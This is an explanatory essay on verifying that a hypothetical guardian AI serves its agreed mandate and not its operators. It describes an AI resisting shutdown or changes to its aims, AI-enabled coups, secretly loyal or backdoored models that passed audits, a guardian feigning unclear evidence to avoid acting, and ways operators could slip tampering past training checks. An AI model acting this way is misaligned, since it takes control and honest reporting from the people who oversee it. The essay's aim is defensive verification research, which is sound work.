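# Verifying to outsiders that a guardian AI serves its mandate rather than its operators

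## What a guardian AI is, and why its operators' word is not evidence

A guardian AI is a very capable AI system with the power to enforce a limited set of protections, such as preventing war between states. It would resemble a peacekeeping force more than a government, because it would stop certain acts and leave the rest of politics alone. Nobody has built one. The idea comes from people who expect AI systems to surpass human experts in most fields, including military planning, and who worry about what states might do to one another as that happens.

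A guardian's mandate is the agreed text that sets out what it must, may and may not do. Its operators are the company, state or coalition that builds it, runs it or can modify it. Everybody else who has to live under it is an outsider, from a rival great power to the public of a small country that had no say in it. Outsiders would want to know whether the guardian does what the mandate requires (its fidelity) and whether it treats like cases alike, whichever party gains (its impartiality). The operators would assure them of both whether or not it was true, so their assurance is not evidence.

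There is no guardian AI to examine, so the available evidence is about methods. It covers what auditors can find out about current AI models and what inspectors learned from decades of checking each other's weapons.

### The night watchman

Eric Neyman, an alignment researcher, sketched such a system in July 2025 in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI well beyond human ability in every area, and alignment is the work of getting an AI to pursue the aims its builders intend. The name comes from the "night-watchman state", a idea in political theory that Robert Nozick popularised, in which a minimal government protects people from violence and theft and keeps its monopoly on force so that it can continue to protect them. Neyman applies the idea to relations between states.

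He assumes a world in which the United States and China are racing towards ASI, most people expect it within a year or two, and researchers have more or less solved alignment. He thinks this world is still frightening. If powerful AI is widely available, small groups could use it for bioterrorism. If one side is about to monopolise it, the other might prefer nuclear war to permanent inferiority.

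The watchman's central job is to prevent invasions, genocides and engineered pandemics, while national police continue to handle ordinary crime. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the watchman would tell Russia that the attack could not succeed. If Russia went ahead anyway, the watchman would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. It would need to observe the world closely enough to notice someone making a virus. Neyman adds some less obvious duties, such as blocking extortion in negotiations and stopping countries from claiming parts of outer space before anyone understands their value.

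Two of the guardian's powers matter most to a state that did not build it. The guardian would prevent competing ASIs, either by stopping the training runs that might produce them or by auditing the results, and it would keep improving itself to stay ahead. It would also resist any attempt to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures that the parties had agreed at the start. An outsider who misjudges its loyalty on the first day may never get a chance to correct the mistake, because once the guardian is running, nobody can build a counterweight to it or switch it off outside those procedures. Most of the checking therefore has to happen before the guardian is put into operation.

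Neyman sees this, and he makes acceptance depend on two conditions. First, the major powers must sign a compromise on the watchman's duties, which he compares to a model spec, the document in which an AI company describes how its model should behave. Second, the process must be transparent enough to assure those powers that the builders trained the system on the agreed text and planted no backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular cue triggers). He would accept less than this, and thinks it "not crazy" to hope for something half as good, in which the powers mostly trust the process. If even that is out of reach, his fallbacks include an American and a Chinese watchman that oversee each other.

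The compromise over the AI's duties would be hard to negotiate, and Neyman expects a fight over Taiwan, but every party can read the text it is signing. The transparency condition concerns the AI's internal workings, which the parties can't check by reading the agreement. Much of the proposal depends on this condition, but Neyman gives it one sentence and no method, which is reasonable for a week's work.

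### A guard strong enough to protect

Rulers have had a version of this problem for as long as they have had armies. A force strong enough to defend the state is also strong enough to take it over, and weakening it to prevent a takeover may leave it unable to defend the state. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites a count in which coups made up more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

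They go on to argue that the dilemma as usually told is too simple, because a general who overthrows the ruler inherits the ruler's enemies. Their model makes this precise. An army with resources m under a general of competence θ beats an opponent with resources x with probability

w(x) = θm / (θm + x).

The ruler's own defences count as 1 and the outside threat as T. If the general stays loyal and defeats the threat, he keeps b, his share of the good things under the present regime, a number between 0 and 1. If he rebels he can get the whole prize, worth 1, but he has to beat the ruler and then the threat, and the attempt costs him c. Comparing the two payoffs, a coup is worth his while when

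w(T) × [w(1) − b] > c.

With θ = 1, m = 4, b = 0.4 and c = 0.1, the left side is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 against a weak threat of T = 1, and the general rebels. Against a grave threat of T = 16, it is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, and he stays loyal. McMahon and Slantchev show that a ruler who knows the size of the threat can always find a mix of rewards and resources that secures loyalty, though sometimes this means a weaker army. The dilemma returns when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does, because a ruler who overestimates the danger will arm him too well.

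Little of the comfort rulers may take from this carries over to a guardian AI. Neyman's watchman keeps the peace by being by far the most capable system in existence and making sure it stays so. Both w(T) and w(1) are then close to 1, and the condition for a coup reduces to 1 − b > c. The outside enemy who kept the general loyal no longer affects the calculation. Outsiders can't safely weaken the guardian either, because it must be able to defeat a great power to stop one from invading its neighbour. The guardian and its operators would also know far more about the world's dangers than the people it protects. Nearly everything then depends on how the guardian is disposed to act.

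An aligned AI has a real advantage over an army, because it has no ambitions of its own, as a general does. But it is always aligned to somebody's aims, and if it is perfectly obedient, whoever gives it orders faces the general's temptation to seize power. Its operators would also find this easier than a general would, because they would have no soldiers to persuade. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, stresses that human reluctance to carry out illegal orders has been one of the main checks on power, and that an AI workforce could remove it. In their analysis, the danger exists whether or not alignment succeeds. If it succeeds, a few people can align the system to themselves. If it fails without anyone noticing, the plotters may win for a while, until the system they relied on takes power for itself.

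### Where a loyalty would be

A guardian AI would presumably be a neural network, as present AI models are. A neural network is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. The weights start out random. During training, developers have the network predict each next fragment of enormous amounts of text, and after every batch an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the predictions would have been slightly better. In a later phase, the developers score the model's answers and actions, and the algorithm adjusts the weights towards whatever scored well. Developers can use a document such as a mandate to guide this scoring or to write training examples, but nobody types in a rule like "protect all states equally". The result is a file that engineers can run, copy or train further, but can't read as they would a contract.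 Anyone who can alter the training data, the scoring or the finished file can therefore alter whom the guardian favours, and an inspector won't find the change by looking for a suspicious line of code.

### Three ways it could go wrong

A guardian might have aims of its own that nobody intended, which is the failure most alignment research addresses. Operators and outsiders largely share an interest in preventing this, because such a guardian would also endanger the people who built it. Outsiders can therefore give the operators' internal safety testing some credit on this question, but not on questions where their interests diverge.

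A guardian AI might be openly loyal to its operators. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar call this a singular loyalty, and they expect it to appear respectable. In one of their scenarios, a military buys robots during a crisis, the developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first. The equivalent for a guardian might be a provision that lets the president of the country that built it suspend an intervention. Outsiders can at least see such a clause, so they can refuse to sign, bargain over it, or prepare for the worst. According to the abstract of *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, public scrutiny, market pressure and ordinary governance may be able to deal with a loyalty that a model spec documents, but a secret loyalty is meant to evade them.

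The third possibility is the hard one. Joe Kwon and colleagues, in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026), define a secret loyalty as an orientation towards a specific actor's interests that somebody has intentionally given a model and that nobody discloses to the affected parties. The actor, whom they call the principal, could be a state, a company, an executive, or anyone else with the means and the motive. Secret loyalties differ in how often they are active and in how much they leave to the model's judgement. A guardian with a narrow one might overlook a certain country's submarines whenever a certain phrase appears in its data. If the loyalty were broad, the guardian would consider every borderline case with the principal's advantage in mind and choose for itself how to help. Neyman's word "backdoor" fits the narrow kind better, and *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard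 Backdoor Threats* treats the existing research on backdoors as only a starting point.

The closest public example of a secret loyalty is ambiguous. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, the model of Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended and said it arose because the model could identify who made it. If that is right, this was not a secret loyalty under the definition above, because nobody meant to create it. But it shows that a widely used model can lean towards one man without its makers announcing it. Deliberate secret loyalties exist so far in research models, which experimenters have trained to have narrow loyalties that survived audits relying on questions and answers alone.

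In April 2025 Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar thought it would be very difficult for operators to do the same to a frontier system unnoticed, because it would take a lot of technical effort from many people. They expected this obstacle to disappear once AI systems did the research. An executive with a workforce of obedient AIs could have them put a loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to the one after, without any human knowing enough to blow the whistle. By May 2026 Kwon and colleagues were describing frontier models as increasingly automating the development of their successors. Outside auditors would have weaker AI than the developer, and might lack access to the training data or the model's internal activity.

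Secret loyalty can take the form of inaction. In the 2025 AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson argues that a coup could succeed if a tenth of a country's military AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotters and the rest did nothing in response to the constitutional crisis. Similarly, a single guardian could enforce its mandate faithfully for years, then act slowly on the one occasion that mattered and plausibly explain that the evidence had been unclear.

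### What a promise is worth

Outsiders have no reason to change their minds when operators announce that their guardian is impartial. Game theorists call a message cheap talk when it takes no money or effort to send and the listener cannot check it. Cheap talk is often informative. For example, a driver who indicates left usually turns left, since drivers gain by being understood. But the listener learns nothing from it when every kind of sender wants the same reaction. Operators want the world to accept their guardian whether or not it is impartial, perhaps more keenly if it isn't, so they will make the announcement either way.

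This is hard on honest operators, because nothing they say can distinguish them from dishonest ones. Even if outsiders were certain that a chief executive was sincere, she could report only what she believed, and she could be wrong. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* raises the possibility that, by the time AI research is automated, several states will have covertly placed people inside the leading AI companies. Those people would be well placed to train in a loyalty that the American government would be largely unaware of.

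To shift an outsider's estimate, something has to happen that is more likely with an impartial guardian than with a partial one. Passing a good audit is an event of that kind. Let p be the outsider's prior, meaning the probability they gave to partiality beforehand. Let d be the detection rate, the share of partial systems that the audit would catch, and f the false-alarm rate, the share of impartial systems that it would wrongly flag. Bayes' rule then gives the doubt that remains after a pass:

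P(partial | passes) = p(1−d) / [p(1−d) + (1−p)(1−f)]

If 300 of 1,000 guardians are partial (p = 0.3) and an audit wrongly fails 5% of impartial ones (f = 0.05), 665 of the 700 impartial guardians pass. If the audit catches 60% of the partial ones, the other 120 also pass. The chance that a guardian that passed is partial is then 120 in 785, or about 0.15. This is half the original doubt, a useful reduction but not enough to reassure many defence ministries. The table gives the remaining doubt for other detection rates, with the same prior of 0.3.

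| What the outsider has | d | f | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operators' claim alone | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| An audit that catches nothing | 0 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| A mediocre audit | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| A good audit | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| An excellent audit | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.004 |

An audit that never catches a dishonest system leaves the outsider very slightly worse off than no audit, because it still rejects a few honest ones. The detection rate also has to hold against the actual operators. An auditor may catch 90% of the partial models that colleagues have planted for practice and do much worse against a developer who knows the tests and has kept adjusting the model until it passes. The value of p also depends on who is asking. A rival state that starts at 0.8 would still be at about 0.63 after the mediocre audit, while an ally that starts at 0.05 would have been fairly unconcerned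 before it.

How much doubt an outsider can tolerate depends on what the guardian can do. Suppose the outsider gains B from living under an impartial guardian and loses L from living under a partial one. Accepting the guardian makes sense only if the remaining doubt is below B / (B + L). If the loss is nine times the gain, the threshold is 0.1, and with the prior and false-alarm rate above, an audit needs to catch about 75% of partial systems. If the loss is 999 times the gain, the threshold is 0.001, and the audit needs to catch 99.8%. A country might lose a disputed valley to a partial system that only monitors a border, but it might permanently lose its independence to one that can disarm any army and forbid any competitor. B is also likely to grow with the guardian's power, since a stronger guard prevents worse wars, and a government that sees war as the alternative will rationally accept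 more doubt. This is probably the best argument for Neyman's hope that trusting the process "mostly" will be enough, but B seems unlikely to grow as fast as L when the loss is irreversible.

### Crypto AG

A reputation for neutrality can serve as an instrument of power, as the well-documented case of the Swiss firm Crypto AG shows. From the 1950s it made machines that governments used to encrypt their diplomatic and military messages. In 1970 the American and West German intelligence services secretly bought the firm. They had it export two grades of machine, a strong one and a weak one whose ciphers they could break with realistic effort. According to *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (Nehring, 2020), more than 120 countries became customers, including Iran, Saudi Arabia and the Vatican. The German service left in 1993, and the CIA carried on until 2018.

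Swiss neutrality was part of Crypto AG's appeal to customers. Swissinfo says the firm did business "under the guise of Swiss neutrality". *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary delegation that oversees the intelligence services, observes that other states have little reason to expect a threat from Switzerland, that firms based there benefit from this image, and that foreign intelligence services may therefore want to use such firms as cover. A customer could correctly believe that Switzerland had no stake in its quarrels without knowing who really owned the company.

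People did become suspicious. The Swiss federal police consulted army signals experts about allegations that Crypto AG's machines were rigged, and in April 1979 the experts advised obtaining a suspect device from abroad. They did not get one until 1982. A year later they reported that they could neither prove nor finally refute the allegation, although the circuitry did not quite match the user manual. Iran later imprisoned Hans Bühler, one of the firm's salesmen, for nine months on suspicion of spying. After his return, the police questioned him and 20 other people connected with the firm between March and November 1994. Two reported alleged tampering, and the rest had heard only rumours. In May 1995 the police closed the case without establishing who owned the company, because they could trace its ownership only as far as a foundation in Liechtenstein. The Swiss foreign intelligence service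 had known who the owners were since the autumn of 1993 and had kept this from the police and from its own ministers. In 1997, at Crypto AG's request, the police sent the firm a letter summarising the fruitless investigation, which it could show to customers.

According to Nehring, most of the employees did not know who owned the firm either, so they could have vouched for it in good faith. The Soviet Union and China escaped because they never bought the machines. The Swiss government did buy them but never received a weak one. GPDel considers it important that Swiss officials had the expertise to test what they bought and could even influence its design. The same report records that a different company sold insecure devices to the Swiss administration, so being Swiss did not by itself protect a buyer.

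The Crypto AG case shows that a false claim of neutrality can hold up for decades, across more than a hundred governments with every reason to be careful. It is a single case that happened to come to light, so it cannot show how common such deception is and should not be used to set p. A guardian's subjects would in some ways be worse placed than Crypto AG's customers. They could not opt out of a guardian that polices the whole world, whereas the customers could buy elsewhere, as Moscow and Beijing did. They would also have nothing like the circuit diagram that an expert with the right Crypto AG machine could compare it with, because a guardian's weights come without one.

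### The links an outsider would need

A careful customer of Crypto AG would have had to find out who owned the firm, whether the design was sound, and whether the machine on the desk followed the design. For a guardian AI the list is longer, and a gap anywhere can undo the work done elsewhere: a spotless training record is worth nothing if the operators are running a different set of weights. An outsider would need:

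1. an agreed mandate, along with a settled answer to who interprets it and who can amend it;
2. evidence that the operators trained the guardian on that mandate and added nothing of their own;
3. tests of its conduct, above all of whether its decisions change when the parties to a dispute trade places;
4. a search of its internal workings for a favoured party that its conduct does not reveal;
5. proof that the weights the inspectors examined are the weights in use, and that they remain so;
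6. a way to do all this without exposing the military and commercial secrets that would lead the operators to refuse;
7. inspectors and tools that rivals can trust, and some means for publics and smaller states, who will never get into the room, to rely on what the inspectors find.

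## The mandate: an agreed text, and who interprets and amends it

To tell whether a guardian is partial, inspectors need to know what an impartial one would do. Suppose the guardian turns back one country's fleet and lets another's sail on. The second fleet may have been on an exercise or going to help an ally, or the guardian may favour the country that sent it. Unless the parties agreed beforehand which ship movements the guardian must stop, each government will judge it by its own idea of fairness and can honestly reach a different verdict. Without that agreement, even an audit's detection rate is meaningless, because nobody has settled which systems count as partial.

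### Monitoring without a rule

A plan can cover monitoring in detail and still leave out the mandate. The AI Futures Project offers its scenario *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, a course the project calls Plan A. According to the summary in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, data centres that train frontier models would publish their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques. Each government could also destroy the other's computing capacity, but would lose its own by doing so.

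A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, calls this half a deal because it contains no procedure for deciding what to prohibit. In the scenario's 2031 episode, a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning after release. American regulators want a ban and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban on both sides. In general, countries ban whatever a majority of them, "weighted by bargaining clout", considers unsafe. The essay objects that agreements exist to narrow what the parties can fight over. The dispute procedures of the World Trade Organization (WTO), for example, are supposed to produce different results than a contest of power would. Governments would hesitate to put their economies at each other's mercy without knowing how they would settle a dispute short of destruction. The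 essay also suggests that the gap is probably deliberate, since any procedure that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing.

One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. He thinks transparency and muddling through case by case are already a significant improvement on the status quo. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that verification can rescue a deal if one side finds the distribution of benefits unacceptable.

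The reply is reasonable for Plan A, where governments still make the decisions. It would not work for a guardian AI, which might have an hour to decide whether a convoy is an invasion and can't wait for two presidents to resolve their disagreement. If the mandate gives no answer, the guardian will still do something, and what it does will depend on who shaped its judgement.

### Faithful to an unfair text

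A guardian can follow its mandate perfectly and still be unfair, because the mandate itself may be unfair. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman would like the guardian to prevent a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, but he accepts that an explicit exception might be needed to get China to sign. If the powers agreed to that exception and China then invaded, the guardian would do exactly what the mandate requires by doing nothing, and it would pass a perfect audit of its fidelity. The Taiwanese could rightly call the system partial, but the partiality would be in the text, where anyone could read it, and a search of the weights for a hidden loyalty would find nothing.

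If inspectors describe the same invasion to the guardian twice, exchanging only the countries' names, a guardian whose mandate has a Taiwan exception should respond differently. Inspectors therefore have to set aside the differences that the mandate requires and treat only the rest as a sign of secret loyalty. That is easy with one named exception, but drafters can also write exceptions that name nobody. A clause allowing a state to use force in any territory it has claimed continuously since 1949 sounds general but would fit China's case and few others. A clause forbidding all changes of border by force treats every state alike, but it suits states that are content with their borders.

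No text is neutral between those who want change and those who don't, so the parties have to bargain over it. Neyman is optimistic about such bargaining and points to the American Constitution, whose drafters compromised on the slave trade and on the representation of large and small states because they all wanted a union. The example is also a warning, because enslaved people had no part in the compromise. Verification can only show the parties that they got the bargain they signed.

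### Treaty-Following AI

*Treaty-Following AI* (2025), by Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi, explores in detail how an AI system might use an agreed text as the standard for its conduct. It builds on Law-Following AI, a proposal by O'Keefe and others for AI agents that serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law, especially when doing the work of government officials. The paper applies this idea to treaties. A state might use such an agent for logistics, intelligence or military planning. The agent would generally obey the state's instructions but refuse any that breached a designated treaty. It would also avoid breaching the treaty on its own initiative while pursuing a lawful goal.

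They worry about what they call henchmen, agents that break a treaty without orders whenever they judge that this would help their state. Other governments could not tell whether the state had ordered the violation and might assume it had, so even a state that meant to keep its word would struggle to make a believable promise.

Developers only train the agent to treat the treaty's text as a limit on the goals and actions it accepts, much as AI companies already train models on a published constitution or model spec. The agent is not a party to the treaty, has no obligations under it and faces no punishment for a breach. It assesses whether an action is lawful, not how a breach would affect its state. An agent might still reason that treaties bind only states, so Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that the treaty expressly cover registered models.

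In the simplest version, the agent writes out its reasoning before it accepts a goal or acts:

1. It looks for ways in which the goal, or the steps towards it, might breach the treaty.
2. It finds the relevant provision and sets out the plausible readings.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other rules of international law or the rulings of a body that the treaty designates, and ranks the readings.
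4. It estimates how likely the action is to be a breach and compares this with the level of legal risk that the parties accept.
5. It refuses if the risk is too high. Otherwise it proceeds, or goes on to consider other costs and benefits.

Whoever controls the fourth step has a lot of power. Suppose the accepted risk is 10% and the agent estimates a 15% chance of a breach. Operators who want the action to go ahead can raise the threshold to 20% or lower the estimate to 9% without changing the wording of the treaty's obligations. A guardian's mandate should therefore specify the threshold, and outsiders need to see the estimates.

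Refusal is also the easier half of a guardian's job, because an agent can obey every prohibition by doing nothing. But a guardian could serve a secret principal by failing to act, so its mandate would have to specify when it must intervene, how quickly, and what it must record when it decides not to. A machine would have little trouble with a long text. Maas and Olasunkanmi imagine treaties with separate obligations for individual military bases and undersea cables, and conditional rules for future technologies. But they doubt that diplomats will always want to negotiate such documents, and warn that longer texts can contain more ambiguities and contradictions.

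Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind The Gap*, reject the central mechanism. They argue that a language model predicts text, so asking it to police its own actions through written reasoning is "merely advanced prompt engineering". They would rely on hard-coded limits on the tools and data the system can reach. They are right that written reasoning can't force a model to comply. Maas and Olasunkanmi do not claim that their loop is the most robust design, and they report evidence that a model's stated reasons can differ from its real ones. In experiments by Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, models correctly described how lawyers establish a rule of customary international law, but then answered particular questions by a general literature search that drew on unsuitable sources, such as reports by non-profits. But access limits are not enough either. They can keep a guardian away from nuclear launch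 systems, but they can't determine whether the troops at a border are on exercise, and the operators would probably set the limits.

### Two ways to read a treaty

The agent needs rules of interpretation, and states already have some. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, an interpreter reads a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The interpreter also considers later agreements between the parties, their practice in applying the treaty, and other relevant international law. If the meaning is still obscure or the result absurd, the interpreter may consult the negotiating records. The Convention does not specify who may interpret a treaty, so Maas and Olasunkanmi see no bar to an AI doing so. The parties would have little left to negotiate about interpretation, because these rules count as customary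 law and apply even to the United States, which never ratified the Convention.

The rules create a problem by directing the interpreter to sources outside the text. Negotiating records are scattered or closed, other relevant law is vast, and someone can fake evidence of how states have acted. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite studies of the Pravda network, a group of websites and social media accounts that published as many as 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated the network's false narratives at least 33% of the time. A similar campaign could give a guardian a false history of how states had applied its mandate. Restricting the guardian to an authenticated register of sources would make this harder, but someone would have to maintain the register.

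The alternative is to write special rules. The Convention allows parties to give terms a special meaning, and they can also set up a tribunal with final authority, as they did for the law of the sea. The tribunal could rule on real incidents as they happened and on invented cases in advance, until the agents had enough case law to extrapolate from. This would tie the agents' interpretations to human judgement. Maas and Olasunkanmi mainly worry that the tribunal might drift so far from what the parties intended that the parties withdraw. Under a guardian that prevents anyone from building a rival, a state might not be able to withdraw in any useful sense, in which case the threat of withdrawal would no longer be a check on the tribunal.

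Neither route removes what seems to be the most serious difficulty for a guardian, which is that many provisions have several defensible readings. A neutral judge looks for the best one, while a foreign ministry's lawyer looks for one that suits the ministry. Maas and Olasunkanmi think states are unlikely to deploy agents that disregard their own interests, and expect that the parties might accept small differences in interpretation. This may work when each side has its own agents and both slant their readings, but a single guardian could choose the defensible reading that favoured its operators every time. It could justify each decision, and its bias would show only in the pattern across them. A mandate should therefore require the best reading, and outsiders need the whole record of decisions, including decisions to do nothing.

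### Who decides the unclear cases

Neyman's first suggestion is something like a court, made up of people, AIs or people with AI assistance. He leaves open who would appoint them. Outsiders could check the court's appointments, its published reasons, and whether similar cases had similar outcomes. If an AI sits on the court or advises it, *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a paper on using AI to interpret contracts, offers useful precautions. The parties agree in advance which model will interpret the text, each side presents its case to the model, and the use of the model is disclosed. The method relies on an agreement's visible terms carrying information about the missing ones, and the paper cautions that they don't in contracts that AI agents draft and assemble. This is a difficulty for Neyman's proposal, because he expects significant AI assistance in finding the compromise.

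Operators could bias a court through the appointment of judges, the AI assistants they supply to those judges, and the choice of which cases count as unclear enough to refer. A court would also be too slow to rule during a missile attack, since it can take months over a disputed fishing zone and a missile arrives in half an hour. For such emergencies, it could only rule on hypothetical cases beforehand and review the guardian's conduct afterwards.

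Neyman's second suggestion is fast enough. The guardian would simulate a named panel of people and do what they would have agreed on, or work out a fair bargain between the world powers, weighted by their strength. An outsider could check very little of this. The list of panellists would be public, and while they were alive inspectors could put sample cases to them and compare their answers with the simulation's. But the guardian would be running the simulation, so the system whose loyalty is in doubt would also produce the judgments it is supposed to follow. Operators could bias the result through the material used to model each panellist or the way the guardian framed the question. Weighting the bargain by power would also build the advantage of the strong into the standard itself.

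*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an essay on how institutions could use AI to preserve their goals for a very long time, describes a third method. The founders store a mind, which could be an AI that has spent a long time discussing with them how to apply their principles in difficult cases. For each unclear case, the institution starts a fresh copy, gives it the facts and asks for a judgment. The copy has had no earlier experiences that could have shifted its values, and digital error correction keeps the stored original intact.

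But someone has to brief the copy on the case, and the choice of summary can sway its judgment. The essay proposes starting several copies, giving each a different summary with the evidence and arguments in a different order, and letting them discuss the case and advise on how to brief further copies. If the verdict depends on the order of the arguments, something is wrong, and a cautious institution can choose an option that is certainly not catastrophic. The essay also suggests having more than one central interpreter, because a single one is a single point of failure.

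A stored mind would appeal to outsiders mainly because they could repeat the consultation, which they can't do with a human court. Each party could hold its own copy, confirm that it matched the others, and put the same case to it with its own briefing. Operators would have their best opportunity to influence the results at the beginning, by building a bias into the reference mind that every faithful copy would reproduce. The parties would therefore have to verify the mind's training as carefully as the guardian's. Later, operators could still influence the briefings, especially where the evidence was secret and the other parties could not prepare their own.

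All three methods depend on someone's account of the facts, which will often come mainly from the guardian's own sensors. Even a scrupulous judge will reach the wrong verdict if told, falsely, that the submarines were never there. If the parties had to choose today, a stored mind for urgent decisions and a human court to review them afterwards would probably give outsiders the most to check, provided both received the raw evidence, not just the guardian's summary.

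### Changing the text

Neyman thinks there should be a way to amend the guardian's duties or retire it, and that doing either should require a consensus of the world's major powers. Requiring consensus protects each power from amendments aimed at it, but also lets any one power block the removal of a harmful clause that it finds useful.

He advises against naming those powers. The United States and China may not matter much in a hundred years, and a mandate that required their consent would preserve their importance by law. It would be as if an important treaty that gave the Vatican significant power were still in force, an analogy he credits to Rose Hadshar. The United Nations Charter is an example on a shorter timescale. Its drafters named five permanent members of the Security Council in 1945, and each can block its own removal because all five must ratify any amendment. A general definition,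 such as any state with more than a certain share of the world's population or output, would avoid this, but somebody would have to measure those shares. The guardian would also influence which states qualify, since it decides which powerful AI systems a country may build.

If operators can amend the mandate secretly, all the other checks lose value over time. Suppose that a good inspection leaves a 4% chance that the guardian is not impartial, and that in each later year there is a 5% chance that the operators secretly change its instructions in their own favour. After ten years, the chance that it is not impartial has risen to 1 − 0.96 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 43%. Public amendments can do similar damage if they are too easy to pass. If a bare majority can rewrite the text and the operators' allies are the majority, a rival that accepts the guardian is also accepting whatever changes those allies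 make next year.

Operators can also change what a mandate means without touching its main text. They might revise an annex that lists recognised borders, or adjust the threshold for acceptable legal risk. The meaning can shift less visibly through practice. The Vienna rules require interpreters to consider how the parties have applied a treaty, and Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that treaty-following agents could treat one another's decisions as evidence of that practice, which would make their readings converge and protect them from planted material. This makes sense for many agents working for several states. But a lone guardian that relied on its own past decisions would be amending its mandate through them, and a biased decision would become a precedent for later ones.

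The amendment rule therefore has to cover the main text, the annexes, the thresholds, the interpreters and the list of admissible sources. Each party should hold an authenticated copy of all of these, and a change should take effect only after it has been published long enough for the other parties to object. Technical controls over updates should stop operators from bypassing this procedure.

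## Checking how the guardian was trained

Once the parties have agreed on a mandate, outsiders need evidence that the operators trained the guardian on it and added nothing of their own. Testing the finished system can miss a narrow loyalty, because no set of tests covers every situation a guardian might meet, and the loyalty might show in only one of them. Inspecting the training is attractive because any loyalty has to get into the weights somehow. If outsiders know everything that went into the training, and can confirm that it produces exactly these weights, there are far fewer ways to introduce a hidden aim.

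A list from the operators of what went into training would not be enough, since they could leave something out. Outsiders can't routinely check the list by repeating the whole training run, because training a frontier model occupies thousands of chips for months. Most research in this area is about checking the list with a fraction of that computing power.

### A run that others can check

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set out the basic method. They call it proof of training data, meaning a procedure by which a developer can convince a verifier that a particular dataset produced a particular set of weights. Combined with the accounting of chips that Shavit (2023) proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, and adapted to a guardian, it would go roughly like this:

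1. Before training, the operators compute a cryptographic hash of the data, the code and the settings, and give the hashes to the verifier. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to make a second file with the same one, so the operators can't swap the data later without the verifier noticing.
2. A public formula turns the hashes of the data into the random numbers that set the model's starting weights and the order in which it sees the data.
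3. During training, the operators save a checkpoint, a full copy of the weights, at regular intervals. The stretch between two checkpoints is a segment.
4. Afterwards, the verifier picks some segments at random. For each, the verifier loads the checkpoint at the start, trains on the declared data, and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end.
5. The verifier works out how much computing the declared run needed and compares this with what the operators' chips did, to rule out a second, undeclared run.

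Without the second step, the operators could invent a training history. They could start the declared run from weights already close to a disloyal model, or craft data that pushed the weights wherever they liked. To craft such data, they would have to know what the weights will be when the model reaches it. If the order of the data depends on the hash of the whole dataset, changing any item reshuffles everything, so they could only guess what those weights will be.

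Because reruns take a lot of computation, Choi and colleagues add a lighter test that the verifier can apply to every segment. It relies on their finding that a language model does unusually well, for a while, on text it has just trained on. If the operators say that a segment used certain documents, the checkpoint at the end of that segment should do unusually well on a sample of them. The main experiments used GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights. A sample of 1% of the data was enough to expose fake checkpoints that the experimenters had calculated instead of reaching by training. The new tests would take about 1.3% as much computation as the original run.

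But the bump can only confirm that declared data went in. A verifier who doesn't know that an extra document exists can't test for it, and in the same experiments this low-compute test missed added data completely. Rerunning the altered segment revealed the addition, even when it was only 5%. *OVIG* (2026), a later proposal for checking training, points out more generally that evidence of data use does not establish that a developer followed the declared process. For a guardian, the reruns matter most because a secret loyalty would be an addition to the declared process.

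### The odds of catching a change

Suppose a run has N segments, the operators altered k of them, and the verifier reruns m, chosen at random after receiving the checkpoints. The verifier misses the tampering only if all m come from the N − k honest segments, so

P(caught) = 1 − C(N−k, m) / C(N, m),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If m is small compared with N, this is close to 1 − (1 − k/N)^m. With 1,000 segments, of which the operators altered 50 and the verifier reruns 10, the chance is about 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Rerunning 100 segments raises it to 99.6%. The table shows how the odds change with the number of altered segments, again out of 1,000.

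| Altered segments | 10 rerun | 100 rerun | 500 rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 5% | 41% | 97% |
| 50 | 40% | 99.6% | almost 100% |

Sampling is therefore good at catching operators who have to falsify a large part of the run. But an operator may need to alter only a small part to plant a loyalty. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a few data points were enough to add a backdoor, and so few would fit easily into one segment. If only one segment is altered, the detection rate equals the share of the run that the verifier repeats, so an outsider who needs the 75% rate from the earlier example would have to repeat three quarters of the training. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors or small direct edits to the weights.

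### Why a rerun doesn't quite match

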